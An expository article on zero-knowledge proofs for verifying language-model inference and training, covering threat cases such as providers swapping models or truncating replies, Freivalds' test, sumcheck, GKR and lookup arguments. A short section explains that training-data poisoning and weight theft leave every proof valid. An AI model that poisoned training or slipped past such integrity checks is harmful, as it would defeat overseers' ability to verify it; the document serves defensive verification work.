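# Zero-knowledge proofs for verifying AI training and inference, and their limits against weight theft and sabotage

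## What a proof of an AI computation claims

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that convinces whoever checks it that a statement is true, and reveals nothing else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 studies of such proofs for machine learning that appeared between June 2017 and August 2025. The statement is usually that a particular neural network, whose weights stay secret, produced a particular output. Such a proof could help customers of a hosted language model check which model wrote the text they receive, since the text itself doesn't show this.

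A language model is a neural network, a long fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Its input and output are text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network is arranged in layers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them on example data. Inference means running the trained network on a new input.

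### Four parties who cannot check

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what the customer cannot find out: which model produced the text, whether the company compressed the weights more coarsely than it advertised, whether the answer stopped early, and whether the random choices behind it used the promised randomness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds the hidden prompt that a provider may put before the customer's own, and the "reasoning budget", which is how much unseen work the model does before it answers. Providers have a reason to cheat because better models can cost more to run. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions culprits other than the provider: routing services, which pass requests on to models and could swap in a cheaper one, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the customer. The quality of the answer is weak evidence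 of whether any of this happened, since a cheaper model can also write a good reply.

An outside evaluator who tests a model and publishes a result also cannot confirm that the company serves that same model to the public. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a user who relies on a published score needs to know that the model ran on the test, that it achieved the score, and that the same model is now answering. The paper proposes publishing a fingerprint of the weights with the score and letting users demand a proof that carries the same fingerprint. The company can send each reply at once and the proof later, or prove only the replies that users challenge. If users choose which replies to challenge at random, they will probably catch a company that often substitutes models, with a small part of the computation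 needed to prove every reply.

Sometimes a model's operator wants to verify its own servers. An intruder or disloyal employee who controls one server could change its output without the company noticing. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives this as a reason for developers to want verifiable inference themselves, regardless of what customers or governments ask for. The suspect server would have to attach proofs to its replies, and a separate machine that the company still trusts would check them.

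The last case is a regulator who is not allowed to see the weights. Enter.co's *FlashProve* describes a rule under which a company would have to prove that it serves only approved models, without opening its weights or hardware to inspection. Cryptography alone is not enough to enforce this rule, because a proof covers only the reply it comes with. If a company secretly runs an unapproved model and attaches no proofs to its replies, there is no false proof to detect, so the regulator needs some other way to catch replies without proofs.

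All four would have an easy task if the company gave them the weights, since they could then run the model themselves, given enough hardware. Companies refuse because the weights are expensive to make and are much of what they have to sell.

### The claim and its parts

Solberg writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r).

Here W stands for the weights, x for the input, r for a random seed and y for the output. F is the computation, which consists of the network's architecture and the rules for turning its final numbers into text. The commitment C_W ties the claim to one set of weights. It is a short public fingerprint of those weights, typically the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that is practically impossible to reverse.

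| Part | What it is | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| C_W | commitment to the weights | everyone |
| F | architecture, constants and rules for choosing tokens | everyone |
| x | input, as tokens | prover and verifier |
| r | random seed | prover and verifier |
| y | output, as tokens | prover and verifier |
| W | weights | prover only |
| intermediate values | results of each layer | prover only |

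For example, suppose a network has two weights, W = (3, 5), and F multiplies each input by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The company publishes a commitment to (3, 5). A customer sends x = (2, 4) and receives y = 26, since 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. The proof must show that F gives 26 for the input (2, 4) with the committed weights, without revealing those weights.

The seed r is needed because language models usually choose their words partly at random. At each step the network gives every possible next token a score, the scores become probabilities, and the program draws one token. Once r is fixed, the draw has one possible outcome. The server must not be free to choose r, or it could try many seeds and choose among the answers. In Solberg's design the customer sends a fresh random number, and the seed is a hash of that number together with C_W, the prompt and the settings for choosing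 tokens. The one remaining trick is for the server to refuse to answer until a customer's number happens to give a favorable seed, so Solberg advises customers to count refusals.

If F omits the rule for when to stop, every shortened version of a correct answer also counts as correct, so a server can cut answers off and still produce valid proofs. If the company puts a hidden instruction in front of the customer's prompt, x is no longer what the customer typed. Solberg's verifier rejects such a proof unless the customer receives the full sequence, whereas Song proposes a system that keeps the hidden prompt secret and still proves the reply. These designs prove different statements, so a customer would need to know which one a provider uses.

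The verifier also needs an honest source for C_W and for the constants in F. Solberg has a public registry supply both and rules out the server, because a server that supplies the constants is choosing the function it will later prove. Anyone can recompute the commitment if the model's weights are public, but if they are secret, outsiders must rely on the company's claim that C_W belongs to its best model. A valid proof shows that the weights committed to in C_W produced the reply. To learn more about those weights, outsiders need other evidence tied to C_W, such as an evaluator's results under the same commitment.

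The equation also assumes that F has exactly one output for each input. Ordinary inference does not quite satisfy this, because it uses rounded decimal arithmetic and its results can change with the order in which a chip adds numbers. Solberg and Anthropic therefore both prove a version of the network in exact integer arithmetic, called the integer model. How closely the integer model matches the original network has to be measured.

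### What makes it a proof

The prover runs the computation and makes the proof. Here it is the company or its server. The verifier checks the proof, and may be the customer, the evaluator, the operator's trusted machine or the regulator. Cryptographers divide the claim into a statement, which is everything the verifier sees (C_W, x, r, y and F), and a witness, which is the secret data that makes the statement true (W and the intermediate values). Peng and colleagues describe a proof system as three programs. The first prepares public keys for a given computation. The second takes the statement and the witness and produces a proof. The third checks the proof using only the keys and the statement, without the weights, and outputs yes or no.

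A commitment must be binding, so that the company cannot find different weights that match C_W after publishing it. For secret models it must also be hiding, so that nobody can work out W from C_W. A plain hash of the toy weights (3, 5) would be binding, but it would not hide them well, since anyone could hash every pair of small numbers and look for the match. Mixing secret random data into the commitment prevents this.

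Completeness means that if the committed weights give y, an honest company can make a proof that the verifier will accept. Without this property, a failed check would not be evidence of cheating.

Soundness protects the verifier against a dishonest prover. If the committed weights do not give y, a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept. But a hash is much shorter than the weights, so many other sets of weights must have the same hash, although nobody can find them. This makes "some weights that match C_W give y" a weak claim, because it might be true only of weights nobody has ever held. Designers therefore often aim for a stronger property, knowledge soundness, under which a prover that convinces the verifier must have matching weights that give y. This property is the "knowledge" in zk-SNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive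 arguments of knowledge), a widely used family of proofs.

Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about W beyond the truth of the statement. The formal definition uses a simulator, an algorithm that is given the statement but not the weights and produces imitation proofs that nobody can tell from real ones. If a simulator can do this without the weights, real proofs cannot carry usable information about them. The simulator does not break soundness, because it relies on an advantage that no real prover has, such as advance access to the verifier's random challenges.

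A proof system can be sound without being zero-knowledge, and Solberg's is an example. Each proof exposes a random sample of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover every weight. This is harmless if the model is public, but a company that used the system for a secret model would gradually reveal its weights.

Succinctness means that the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation it covers. Peng and colleagues note that checking usually takes much less computation than proving, which lets a customer without a data centre act as verifier. Proofs can be more or less succinct. Solberg's are more than 100 megabytes each, and Solberg regards them as suited to auditors for now.

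### Integrity, confidentiality and good behaviour

People who hear that a company can "prove" its model's answers may take this to mean any of three different things: that the stated computation ran (integrity), that the weights stay secret (confidentiality), or that the model is safe, honest, fair or whatever else its users need it to be (good behaviour).

A sound proof establishes integrity. Making it zero-knowledge ensures only that the proof itself does not weaken confidentiality. It does not protect the server that stores the weights. Isolating that server requires other tools, such as the trusted hardware in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Nor does a proof hide what the outputs reveal. In the toy case, a customer can send (1, 0) and receive 3, then send (0, 1) and receive 5, and so learn both weights even though the proofs leaked nothing. Real networks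 are far harder to reconstruct from their outputs, but the zero-knowledge property covers only the proof, not the output y. Current systems do not generally hide the architecture either. South and colleagues acknowledge this of their own system, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports it of Anthropic's prototype.

A company can prove that the committed weights produced an answer even if the answer is harmful, so the proof is not evidence of good behaviour unless the statement being proved is itself a test of behaviour. South and colleagues construct such statements by proving the model's output on every item of a test set. A further proof can confirm that these proofs are valid and that the final score follows from them. A company can then prove that the weights behind C_W reached a given score on a test for, say, racial bias,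 and later prove that the same weights are answering customers.

The value of such a result depends on the test. South and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system can have high overall accuracy while doing much better on white and male faces than on others. An auditor who has the individual outputs can look for such gaps. But a company may prefer to prove only the overall accuracy, partly because outsiders could use the outputs to train a copycat model. In that case, nobody outside the company can break the score down by group.

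A proof cannot detect weight theft, the unauthorized copying of weights, because copying changes nothing in y = F(W, x, r). Proofs made after the theft are as valid as those made before it. Sabotage is the alteration of a model, its training data or its outputs so that it misbehaves, and whether a proof exposes it depends on when it happens. If an intruder changes the weights on a server after the developer has published C_W, any reply that differs as a result will fail the check, as will any reply that someone alters on its way to the customer. If someone poisoned the training data earlier, the developer unknowingly commits to the damaged weights and every proof passes.

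A proof of training covers an earlier stage. Peng and colleagues define it as showing that the weights came from running a declared procedure on committed data. This rules out a secret change to the weights between the declared training run and the commitment, but it does not show that the data were clean.

Evidence about these proofs comes from theorems, benchmarks, attempted attacks and threat analyses. A theorem can show that cheating is infeasible under stated assumptions, but only for the protocol as written. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports the developers' warning that their paper, formally verified protocol and running code may not match. Benchmarks measure the resources a proof requires for one model on one set of machines. A successful attack shows that a particular implementation accepts false statements,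 but a failed attack shows little. Threat analyses identify which thefts and acts of sabotage would leave every proof valid, though they can miss attackers nobody thought to include.

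## Theorems on checking neural network arithmetic cheaply

Neural networks are unusually well suited to proofs of correct computation because running them is mostly matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a matrix product with far fewer operations than it takes to compute one.

Each layer of a neural network stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. When a server processes many tokens together, the numbers that describe those tokens form another matrix, which the server multiplies by a weight matrix. To compute each entry of the product, the server pairs the entries in one row of the first matrix with those in one column of the second, multiplies each pair and adds the results. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues note in *Maverick* (2026) that such linear operations make up most of the computation in a language model.

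### Freivalds' test

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check a claimed matrix product C = AB. The verifier picks a random column vector r, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C = AB, the two agree for every r. The verifier only multiplies matrices by vectors, which takes much less computation than multiplying two matrices.

Take A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]], whose product is C = [[19,22],[43,50]]. With r = (1,1), the verifier gets Br = (11,15) and A(Br) = (41,93). Adding up the rows of C also gives (41,93), so the test passes. Now suppose the server returns 51 in place of 50. If the verifier draws each entry of r as 0 or 1, there are four possible vectors:

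| r | A(Br) | Cr with the wrong entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | missed |
| (1,0) | (19,43) | (19,43) | missed |
| (0,1) | (22,50) | (22,51) | caught |
| (1,1) | (41,93) | (41,94) | caught |

The wrong entry sits in the second column, so the test misses it whenever the second entry of r is 0. That happens half the time, and no error in any matrix goes undetected more often. Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove this in *CSE525*, a set of university lecture notes. Let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors. The test misses the errors only if Dr = 0. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d·r_j + t, where t is the sum of the terms that come from the other entries of r. Suppose the verifier draws those other entries first, which fixes t. Then d·r_j + t is zero only if r_j = −t/d, so at most one value of r_j lets the error through.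 If r_j is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the verifier draws that value with probability at most 1/2.

The same argument gives a much better bound if r_j can take more values. Proof systems work in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime p, where results wrap around to stay between 0 and p − 1 and division by anything except 0 is possible. If the verifier draws r_j from all p values, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/p. For p = 2^61 − 1, a common choice, that is less than 1 in 10^18. With 0/1 vectors, the verifier would need to repeat the test about 60 times to match this, since each repetition only halves the risk.

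The check depends on the server fixing C before it learns r. A server that knew r would be (1,1) could return a bottom row of (44,49). Both entries are wrong, but they still add up to 93, so the row passes.

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications and n³ additions, or about 1.4 × 10^11 operations when n = 4,096. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 2n² operations each time, or about 10^8 in total for the same n. Checking therefore takes about 1,400 times fewer operations than computing the product, and this ratio grows in proportion to n. The faster multiplication method that Alexandrova and Lei cite still takes time proportional to about n^2.37, compared with n² for the test.

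### Sumcheck for a matrix product

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to have A, B and C. A network multiplies one matrix after another, so the server would have to send every intermediate result, which is a lot of data and would reveal too much about a secret model. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives a test for matrix products that avoids this. It builds on sumcheck (Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, 1992), a protocol that reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one value at a random point.

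The first step is to turn each matrix into a polynomial. For the matrix A above, the polynomial is a(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y. If rows and columns are numbered from 0, putting in a row number for x and a column number for y gives the matching entry, for instance a(1,0) = 3. Likewise, b(x,y) = 5 + 2x + y and c(x,y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. These polynomials, called multilinear extensions, are the only ones that fit the matrices without raising any variable above the first power. They also have values at points such as (2,3), where the matrices have no row or column.

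Since C = AB, the polynomials satisfy

c(x,y) = a(x,0)·b(0,y) + a(x,1)·b(1,y)

for every x and y in the field. The verifier can therefore test the whole product at one random point. Let p = 101 and suppose the verifier draws the point (2,3). From the C that the server sent, it computes c(2,3) = 100. The prover must now show that g(0) + g(1) = 100, where g(k) = a(2,k)·b(k,3). It sends the polynomial g(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It still doesn't know whether this g is the right one, so it draws another random number, say 2, and gets g(2) = 84. Finally it computes a(2,2) = 7 and b(2,3) = 12 from the matrices themselves. Their product is 84, and the verifier accepts.

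If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the verifier would have computed c(2,3) = 106, which is 5 modulo 101. The true g adds up to 100, so sending it would fail the check immediately. The prover could instead send 43 + 18X + 2X², which adds up to 5 modulo 101, but at X = 2 this gives 87, while the matrices give 84. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so any false polynomial the prover sends would pass the check at the second random draw with probability at most 2/101.

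With 4,096 rows and columns, each row or column number has twelve binary digits, and the sum has 4,096 terms in place of two. The protocol then takes twelve rounds:

1. The prover sends C. The verifier draws a random point (u,v), where u and v each consist of twelve field elements, and computes c(u,v). The prover's task is to show that g(k) = a(u,k)·b(k,v), summed over all twelve-digit binary strings k, equals c(u,v).
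2. The prover leaves the first digit of k as a variable X and sums over the other eleven. This gives a quadratic polynomial g₁(X), which the prover sends as its values at 0, 1 and 2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c(u,v), draws a random s₁ and computes g₁(s₁).
3. The prover sets the first digit to s₁, leaves the second as a variable and sums over the remaining ten to get g₂(X). The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(s₁) and draws s₂. The two parties go on like this until they have dealt with all twelve digits.
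4. The verifier computes a(u,s)·b(s,v) at the point s = (s₁, …, s₁₂) and compares it with g₁₂(s₁₂).

A prover that starts with a false sum has to send a false g₁, because the true g₁ adds up to the true sum. Unless the false g₁ happens to agree with the true one at s₁, the prover has to make another false claim in the second round, and so on until the verifier computes the true value itself and detects the error. The prover escapes detection over the twelve rounds with probability at most 24/p. A wrong C also agrees with the right one at (u,v) with probability at most 24/p. For p = 2^61 − 1, these two bounds add up to about 2 × 10^−17.

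Apart from C, the prover sends only 36 numbers. Its extra work is also small, because the number of terms in the sum halves with every round. Thaler proves that if the matrices can be multiplied in time T(n), the prover needs only T(n) plus time proportional to n². In his experiment with 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds with ordinary integers and the proof added 0.13 seconds. The verifier took 2.89 seconds. However, the same multiplication took 73.65 seconds in field arithmetic, so the added time is much more than 0.13 seconds for a prover that has to do all its work in the field.

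### Passing a claim back through the layers

At the end of the small example, the verifier needed a(2,2) = 7 and b(2,3) = 12. Suppose A holds the weights of one layer and B = EX is the output of the previous layer, where E holds the previous layer's weights and X is its input. A verifier that knows the weights can compute a(2,2), but it hasn't seen B. So the prover states that b(2,3) = 12, and the two parties run a second sumcheck on B = EX to test this claim. The second sumcheck ends with one value for E and one for X, both of which the verifier can compute, so the prover never has to send B.

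Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum described this way of working backward in 2008, for any computation made of layers of additions and multiplications in a field. In their protocol, GKR, the prover first states the output. A sumcheck turns this into a claim about the previous layer, and further sumchecks repeat the step until the verifier has a claim about the input, which it can check. If the output is false, each of these claims is false too, unless the prover gets lucky at some layer.

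In the general case, each addition or multiplication takes two values from the previous layer, so each sumcheck leaves two claims to test, each about that layer at a different point. If the verifier tested both separately, the number of claims would double at every layer. Instead, the prover sends a polynomial that describes the previous layer along the line through the two points. The verifier checks that the polynomial matches both claims, picks a random point on the line, and continues with only the claim at that point.

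The verifier also has to know which values feed into which operations. It can work this out from a short formula if the connections follow a regular pattern, but otherwise it must first go through the whole circuit. Regularity also helps the prover. For a circuit with S operations, a naive prover can take time proportional to S³, which Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced to S log S. Thaler then reduced it to S for regular circuits, which made the prover 200 to 250 times faster in his tests and less than ten times slower than a program that computes the result without a proof.

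His matrix protocol does better still, because it treats a whole matrix product as one step and skips the individual additions and multiplications inside it. To show how much communication the protocol can save, Thaler considers finding the diameter of a graph with a million nodes, which involves repeatedly squaring a matrix to get a single number. Sending even one of the intermediate matrices would take terabytes, whereas the protocol exchanges kilobytes.

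### SafetyNets

In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) combined these protocols for neural networks, and believed they were the first to verify a deep network's execution this way. They used Thaler's protocol for the matrix products and designed a second sumcheck for the activation functions, which a network applies to each number separately between those products. The usual activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but it is not a low-degree polynomial. They had their networks square each number instead, which takes one multiplication. They left the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, to the client.

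The networks were small even for 2017. One had three layers and recognized handwritten digits, and the other had four and recognized speech sounds. Networks trained with squares were about as accurate as networks trained with ReLU on all three tasks tested. On the speech network, with inputs in batches of 256 to 2,048, the client checked the results 8 to 82 times faster than it could have run the network, and the server spent 5% more time than it would have without a proof. The client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes per batch. The chance of missing a wrong result was below 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion.

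The 5% figure is less general than it looks. The baseline network ran on a laptop processor and already used field arithmetic, so the figure excludes the overhead of switching from ordinary arithmetic. The client also knew the weights, so the server did not have to commit to or hide anything.

Squaring caused a further problem because it makes numbers grow quickly. The weights and inputs of a trained network are fractions, which must be multiplied by a scaling factor and rounded to become integers. Ghodsi and colleagues tried different factors on a harder set of digit images. With a factor of 4 for both weights and inputs, the largest number in the network was about 4 × 10^8, but the rounding was so coarse that 18.8% of the answers were wrong. A factor of 16 cut the error rate to 3.6% but raised the largest number to about 10^15. With a factor of 64, the largest number was over 10^21, too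 big for the field with p = 2^61 − 1, even though the network had only three layers.

### Why language models suit these protocols

Today's language models have dozens of layers, but other features make them easier to check. Their sequence of operations is public and hardly depends on the data, whereas an ordinary program has many branches, and a proof must account for the ones it took. Thaler cites a comparison by Vu and colleagues in which GKR was much more efficient for programs with almost no branching, while a different kind of proof suited programs with complicated control flow. Peng and colleagues attribute the popularity of sumcheck and GKR in this field to the layered structure of neural networks. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. They send each token through only some of their weights, so a proof must also show that the server chose the right ones.

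Most of the layers have the same shape. Solberg uses this to speed up a prover for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers. The program records the sequence of graphics-chip instructions that proves one middle layer, then replays it for the others. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, so a company can commit to them once and use that commitment for many proofs. It can also reuse any other preparation that depends only on the weights.

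Finally, language models tolerate low-precision numbers. The matrix products in Solberg's system take 8-bit integers as inputs. Even a sum of 32,768 products stays within about 2^29, which fits in a field whose prime p is just under 2^31, and processors handle numbers of this size quickly. The bound also matters for soundness. A sum larger than p would wrap around, and a prover could then pass off a wrong integer that equals the right one modulo p. Solberg avoids the runaway growth of numbers in SafetyNets by rounding them back down between steps. Rounding isn't an addition or a multiplication, though, so it needs its own proof.

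### Where the saving shrinks

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and for each token the server multiplies a weight matrix by a vector. Freivalds' test saves no work in this case. To check a claimed product y = Mx, the verifier would draw a random vector r and combine the rows of M using the entries of r as coefficients, which takes as many operations as computing Mx directly.

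One remedy is to wait until the reply is finished before checking it. Although the server produced the tokens in order, the verifier can then treat them as columns of one matrix and combine the rows of M only once. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and 128 tokens, checking takes about 120 times fewer operations than computing. However, the customer reads the reply before anyone has checked it.

The other remedy is for the verifier to combine the rows of M in advance with a secret r and reuse the result, but each use risks leaking something about r, and a server that learns r can cheat. Merbaum and colleagues found a way to do the preparation in public. They first encode the matrix with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error in the result over many positions. The verifier then checks only a few rows chosen at random, which will probably catch the error. Without the code, this check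 would almost always miss a single wrong entry. The encoded matrix depends only on the weights, so anyone who has them can recompute it. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the verifier needs 7.27 milliseconds, including the time to hide its input from the server, compared with 135.12 milliseconds to do the multiplication itself. This only works for open models, because the verifier needs data computed from the weights.

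Secret weights add overhead to sumcheck too. At the end of each matrix protocol, the verifier needs the value of the weight polynomial at a random point, which it can't compute without the weights. The prover has to supply the value and prove that it matches the commitment.

Softmax and normalization, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size, use exponentials, square roots and division instead of matrix products. Division in a finite field works differently from ordinary division. For example, modulo 101, one third is 34, because 3 · 34 = 102, which wraps around to 1. Merbaum and colleagues have the client do these steps in ordinary arithmetic. A client that isn't allowed to see the model's intermediate values can't do that, so the prover must cover these steps too, usually with lookup arguments, which show that each result appears in a fixed table. Proving these steps takes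 much longer than computing them. Solberg counts about 7 × 10^11 lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B.

Long texts make this worse because of attention, the part of a language model that compares every token with the ones before it. The work it requires grows with the square of the text's length, and at 16,384 tokens it makes up about half of the total in Solberg's system. Attention consists largely of matrix products, but both matrices in each product depend on the text, so nobody can prepare them in advance. Between these products, attention also applies a softmax to all the comparisons.

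The theorems on fast checking also do not guarantee fast proving. Thaler's prover adds almost no work to computing a matrix product, and SafetyNets added 5%, but Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, even without hiding the weights. Solberg's system has to commit to the network's weights and intermediate values and prove every rounding step and every softmax, which the earlier systems did not have to do.

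## Theorems on proving a whole network without revealing its weights

Recent systems for proving a whole language model work in broadly the same way. The prover converts the model to integer arithmetic, commits to the weights, runs the model and commits to the intermediate values. It then proves the matrix products by sumcheck and the other steps by lookup, working from the output back to the input. This leaves claims about the committed data at random points, which the prover proves by opening the commitments at those points. To keep the weights secret, the prover masks whatever these steps would otherwise reveal.

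### One layer in integers

Nearly all language models are transformers, and Qwen2.5-32B is a typical one. Each layer receives a row of 5,120 numbers for every token. It normalizes the row and multiplies it by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Attention multiplies queries by keys to score how much each token should draw on earlier ones, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and uses the probabilities to average the values. Another part of the layer then expands each row to 27,648 numbers, applies a smooth function called SiLU, and shrinks the row back to 5,120.

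The original model does all this with rounded decimals, while an integer model counts in small fixed units. Solberg uses units of 1/1,024 for the rows passed between this model's layers, so 1.5 becomes 1,536. Before each matrix product, the program rounds every row to integers between −127 and 127 and records one power of two as its scale. The weights have the same range, with one scale per column. All the terms in a dot product then share a scale, so their sum is an exact integer, and the program can apply the scale once at the end by dividing by a power of two and rounding. A finite field has no negative numbers, so −1 becomes p − 1.

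For some steps, the prover can do the difficult computation outside the proof and prove only that the answer is right. Normalization, for example, needs a square root. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), the prover supplies an integer R and shows that R² ≤ Q + 1 < (R + 1)², where Q is the average of the squared numbers in the row, rounded down. But "less than" has no natural meaning in a field where numbers wrap around, so the proof also needs limits on the size of the numbers.

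### Wraparound

The network's arithmetic uses ordinary integers, but the proof checks equations only modulo p. If p is 17, a prover could claim that 3 × 6 = 1 and pass, because 18 and 1 are equal modulo 17. The proof can prevent this by also showing that both factors lie between 0 and 4 and the result between 0 and 16. The true product is then at most 16, so the claimed result can match it modulo 17 only if the two are equal.

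Solberg's dot products stay within about 2^29 in either direction. His prime p is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or about 2.13 billion, so the possible sums span about half the field and no two of them are equal modulo p. Attention multiplies probabilities of up to 2^10 by 8-bit values, so over a million tokens the sum could reach 2^37, which is too large for the field. Solberg therefore adds these products in blocks of 4,096 tokens, which keeps each block's total below 2^29, and rounds the totals before adding them together.

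Rounding needs its own range limits. Suppose the model halves 5 and rounds up to get c = 3. The proof can check this by showing that 5 + 1 − 2c is either 0 or 1, and for c = 3 it is 0. But c = 11 also passes, because 6 − 22 = −16, which equals 1 modulo 17. Checking that c is at most 7 rules out 11.

Such gaps are easy to overlook in a real system. One of Solberg's normalization steps multiplies a small sum of squares by a power of two to bring it into the range of a table. If the sum is 130,050 and the prover picks 2^14, the product is p + 32,767, which wraps around to 32,767. That is a valid table entry, so the proof would pass with the wrong power of two. Solberg prevents this by limiting the sums that this step may multiply.

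Solberg proves that, with all the limits in place, every equation in the system holds modulo p exactly when it holds for ordinary integers. A companion result shows that each step has only one acceptable output for a given input. Together they mean that any values that pass every check are the ones an honest run of the model would produce. Both results assume that the weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for an open model. For a secret one, the company would have to prove it once per release, with a lookup for each of about 33 billion weights. Solberg has not implemented this proof.

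Some earlier systems need much less of this care because they use much larger primes. Solberg notes that zkLLM and zkGPT, two provers for language models, work in fields where one element can hold any intermediate value. Their primes have about 255 bits, so each multiplication takes many more processor instructions than in a 31-bit field.

### Committing before the challenges

Next, the prover fixes the data that the proof will be about. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats each table of numbers, such as a weight matrix or a layer's output, as a multilinear extension, the kind of polynomial that sumcheck uses. The prover then makes a polynomial commitment, which lets it later reveal the polynomial's value at one point and prove that the value is correct without sending the whole polynomial. Unlike the weights, the intermediate values need a new commitment for every run.

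For 16,384 tokens, Solberg's prover commits to about 6 × 10^11 numbers, which take up several terabytes. It can't keep them all in memory, so it commits to one layer at a time, stores only the input to each layer, and recomputes the rest as needed. It also doesn't commit to numbers that sumcheck can tie to committed ones, including the attention scores and the raw results of matrix products.

The prover must finish these commitments before it learns the random numbers used to test them. Otherwise it could pick false values that pass, just as a server that knows the random vector in Freivalds' test can choose errors that cancel.

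### Proving the non-linear steps by lookup

For the exponentials in softmax, the prover and verifier share a table that pairs each possible input with its rounded result. The prover has to show that every pair it used is in the table. Solberg and many others do this with LogUp, a lookup argument that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. It rests on the identity

sum of 1/(X − f_i) = sum of m_j/(X − t_j).

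The f_i are the values that the prover looked up, the t_j are the table entries, and m_j is the number of times that entry t_j was used. Take the values 2, 2, 5 and a table that contains 0 to 7. Then m_2 = 2, m_5 = 1 and all the other counts are 0, so both sides equal

2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5).

The verifier draws a random X only after the prover has committed to the values and the counts. Suppose X = 10 and the arithmetic is modulo 17. The left side is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/5. Since 8 × 15 = 120 and 5 × 7 = 35 both leave remainder 1, 1/8 is 15 and 1/5 is 7. The left side is therefore 15 + 15 + 7 = 37, or 3 modulo 17. The right side is 2 · 15 + 7, which is also 3 modulo 17.

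Suppose the prover replaces 5 with 9, which is not in the table. The left side becomes 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 9). No choice of counts can reproduce the term 1/(X − 9), because no table entry has X − 9 as its denominator. The two sides are therefore different functions. Clearing the denominators leaves a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 8, so the sides can agree at no more than eight values of X. If X were drawn from only 17 values, the test could miss the false value almost half the time. Solberg instead draws X from an extension field, a larger field built on top of a smaller one, with about 2^124 elements. Even with a billion lookups in one argument, a false value then goes undetected with probability about 2^−93.

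LogUp fails if one argument contains too many lookups, because counts in the field are also taken modulo p. With p = 17, if the prover looks up the false value 9 17 times, the left side is 17/(X − 9), which is 0 modulo 17. The prover can then set every count to 0 and pass, though none of its values is in the table. This can't happen with fewer than p lookups, because the number of copies of a false value is then never a multiple of p. Solberg's longest proof has more than 300p lookups. He splits them into more than 600 chunks of at most 2^30 lookups, each with its own counts.

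To look up a pair (x, y), such as an input and its exponential, the prover combines it into one number x + βy. The verifier draws β at random after the prover has committed to the pairs, so a wrong pair is very unlikely to match a table row. For a range check, such as showing that a number lies between 0 and 255, the prover looks the number up in a table of those 256 numbers. Neither party needs to divide, because the prover can add the fractions in pairs using a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd and prove each round of additions with GKR.

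Softmax needs one more safeguard because the program subtracts every score from the highest score in its row before looking up the exponential, and a prover could misstate that highest score. If the stated value is too low, at least one difference is negative and becomes a huge number modulo p, far beyond the end of the table, so the lookup fails. To rule out a value that is too high, Solberg requires the prover to identify the token that attains the score and prove the match with another lookup.

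### From the output back to the weights

Liang and colleagues combine these pieces as GKR does, by passing a claim from the output back to the input. This leaves a claim about each layer's secret weights and some claims about committed intermediate values. The prover must settle these claims by opening commitments.

Wang's design cuts each matrix product into small pieces and proves each piece separately. It then merges the proofs in pairs, by proving that both proofs in a pair are valid, until only one remains. The size of this final proof doesn't depend on the size of the model. To connect one step with the next, each proof includes a weighted sum of all the entries in a matrix, with powers of a random number as the weights. If the output of one step and the input of the next have the same weighted sum, they are almost certainly the same matrix. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026)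 also builds proofs from separate operations, so that it can reuse the same parts for models with different architectures.

### Hash trees and elliptic curves

We can use the toy weights (3, 5) to show how a prover opens a commitment based on hashes and error-correcting codes. Their multilinear extension is w(x) = 3 + 2x, which gives 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. Suppose the proof ends with the claim that w(4) = 11, modulo 17.

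To commit to the weights, the company first used them as the coefficients of another polynomial, f(X) = 3 + 5X, and evaluated it modulo 17 at 1, −1, 4 and −4, which gave 8, 15, 6 and 0. Two different polynomials of this form agree at no more than one point, so any other pair of weights would change at least three of the four numbers. This encoding is called a Reed–Solomon code. The company then built a Merkle tree by hashing each number, hashing the hashes in pairs, and repeating this until one hash, the commitment, was left. To reveal one of the four numbers later, the company sends it with the few neighboring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the commitment.

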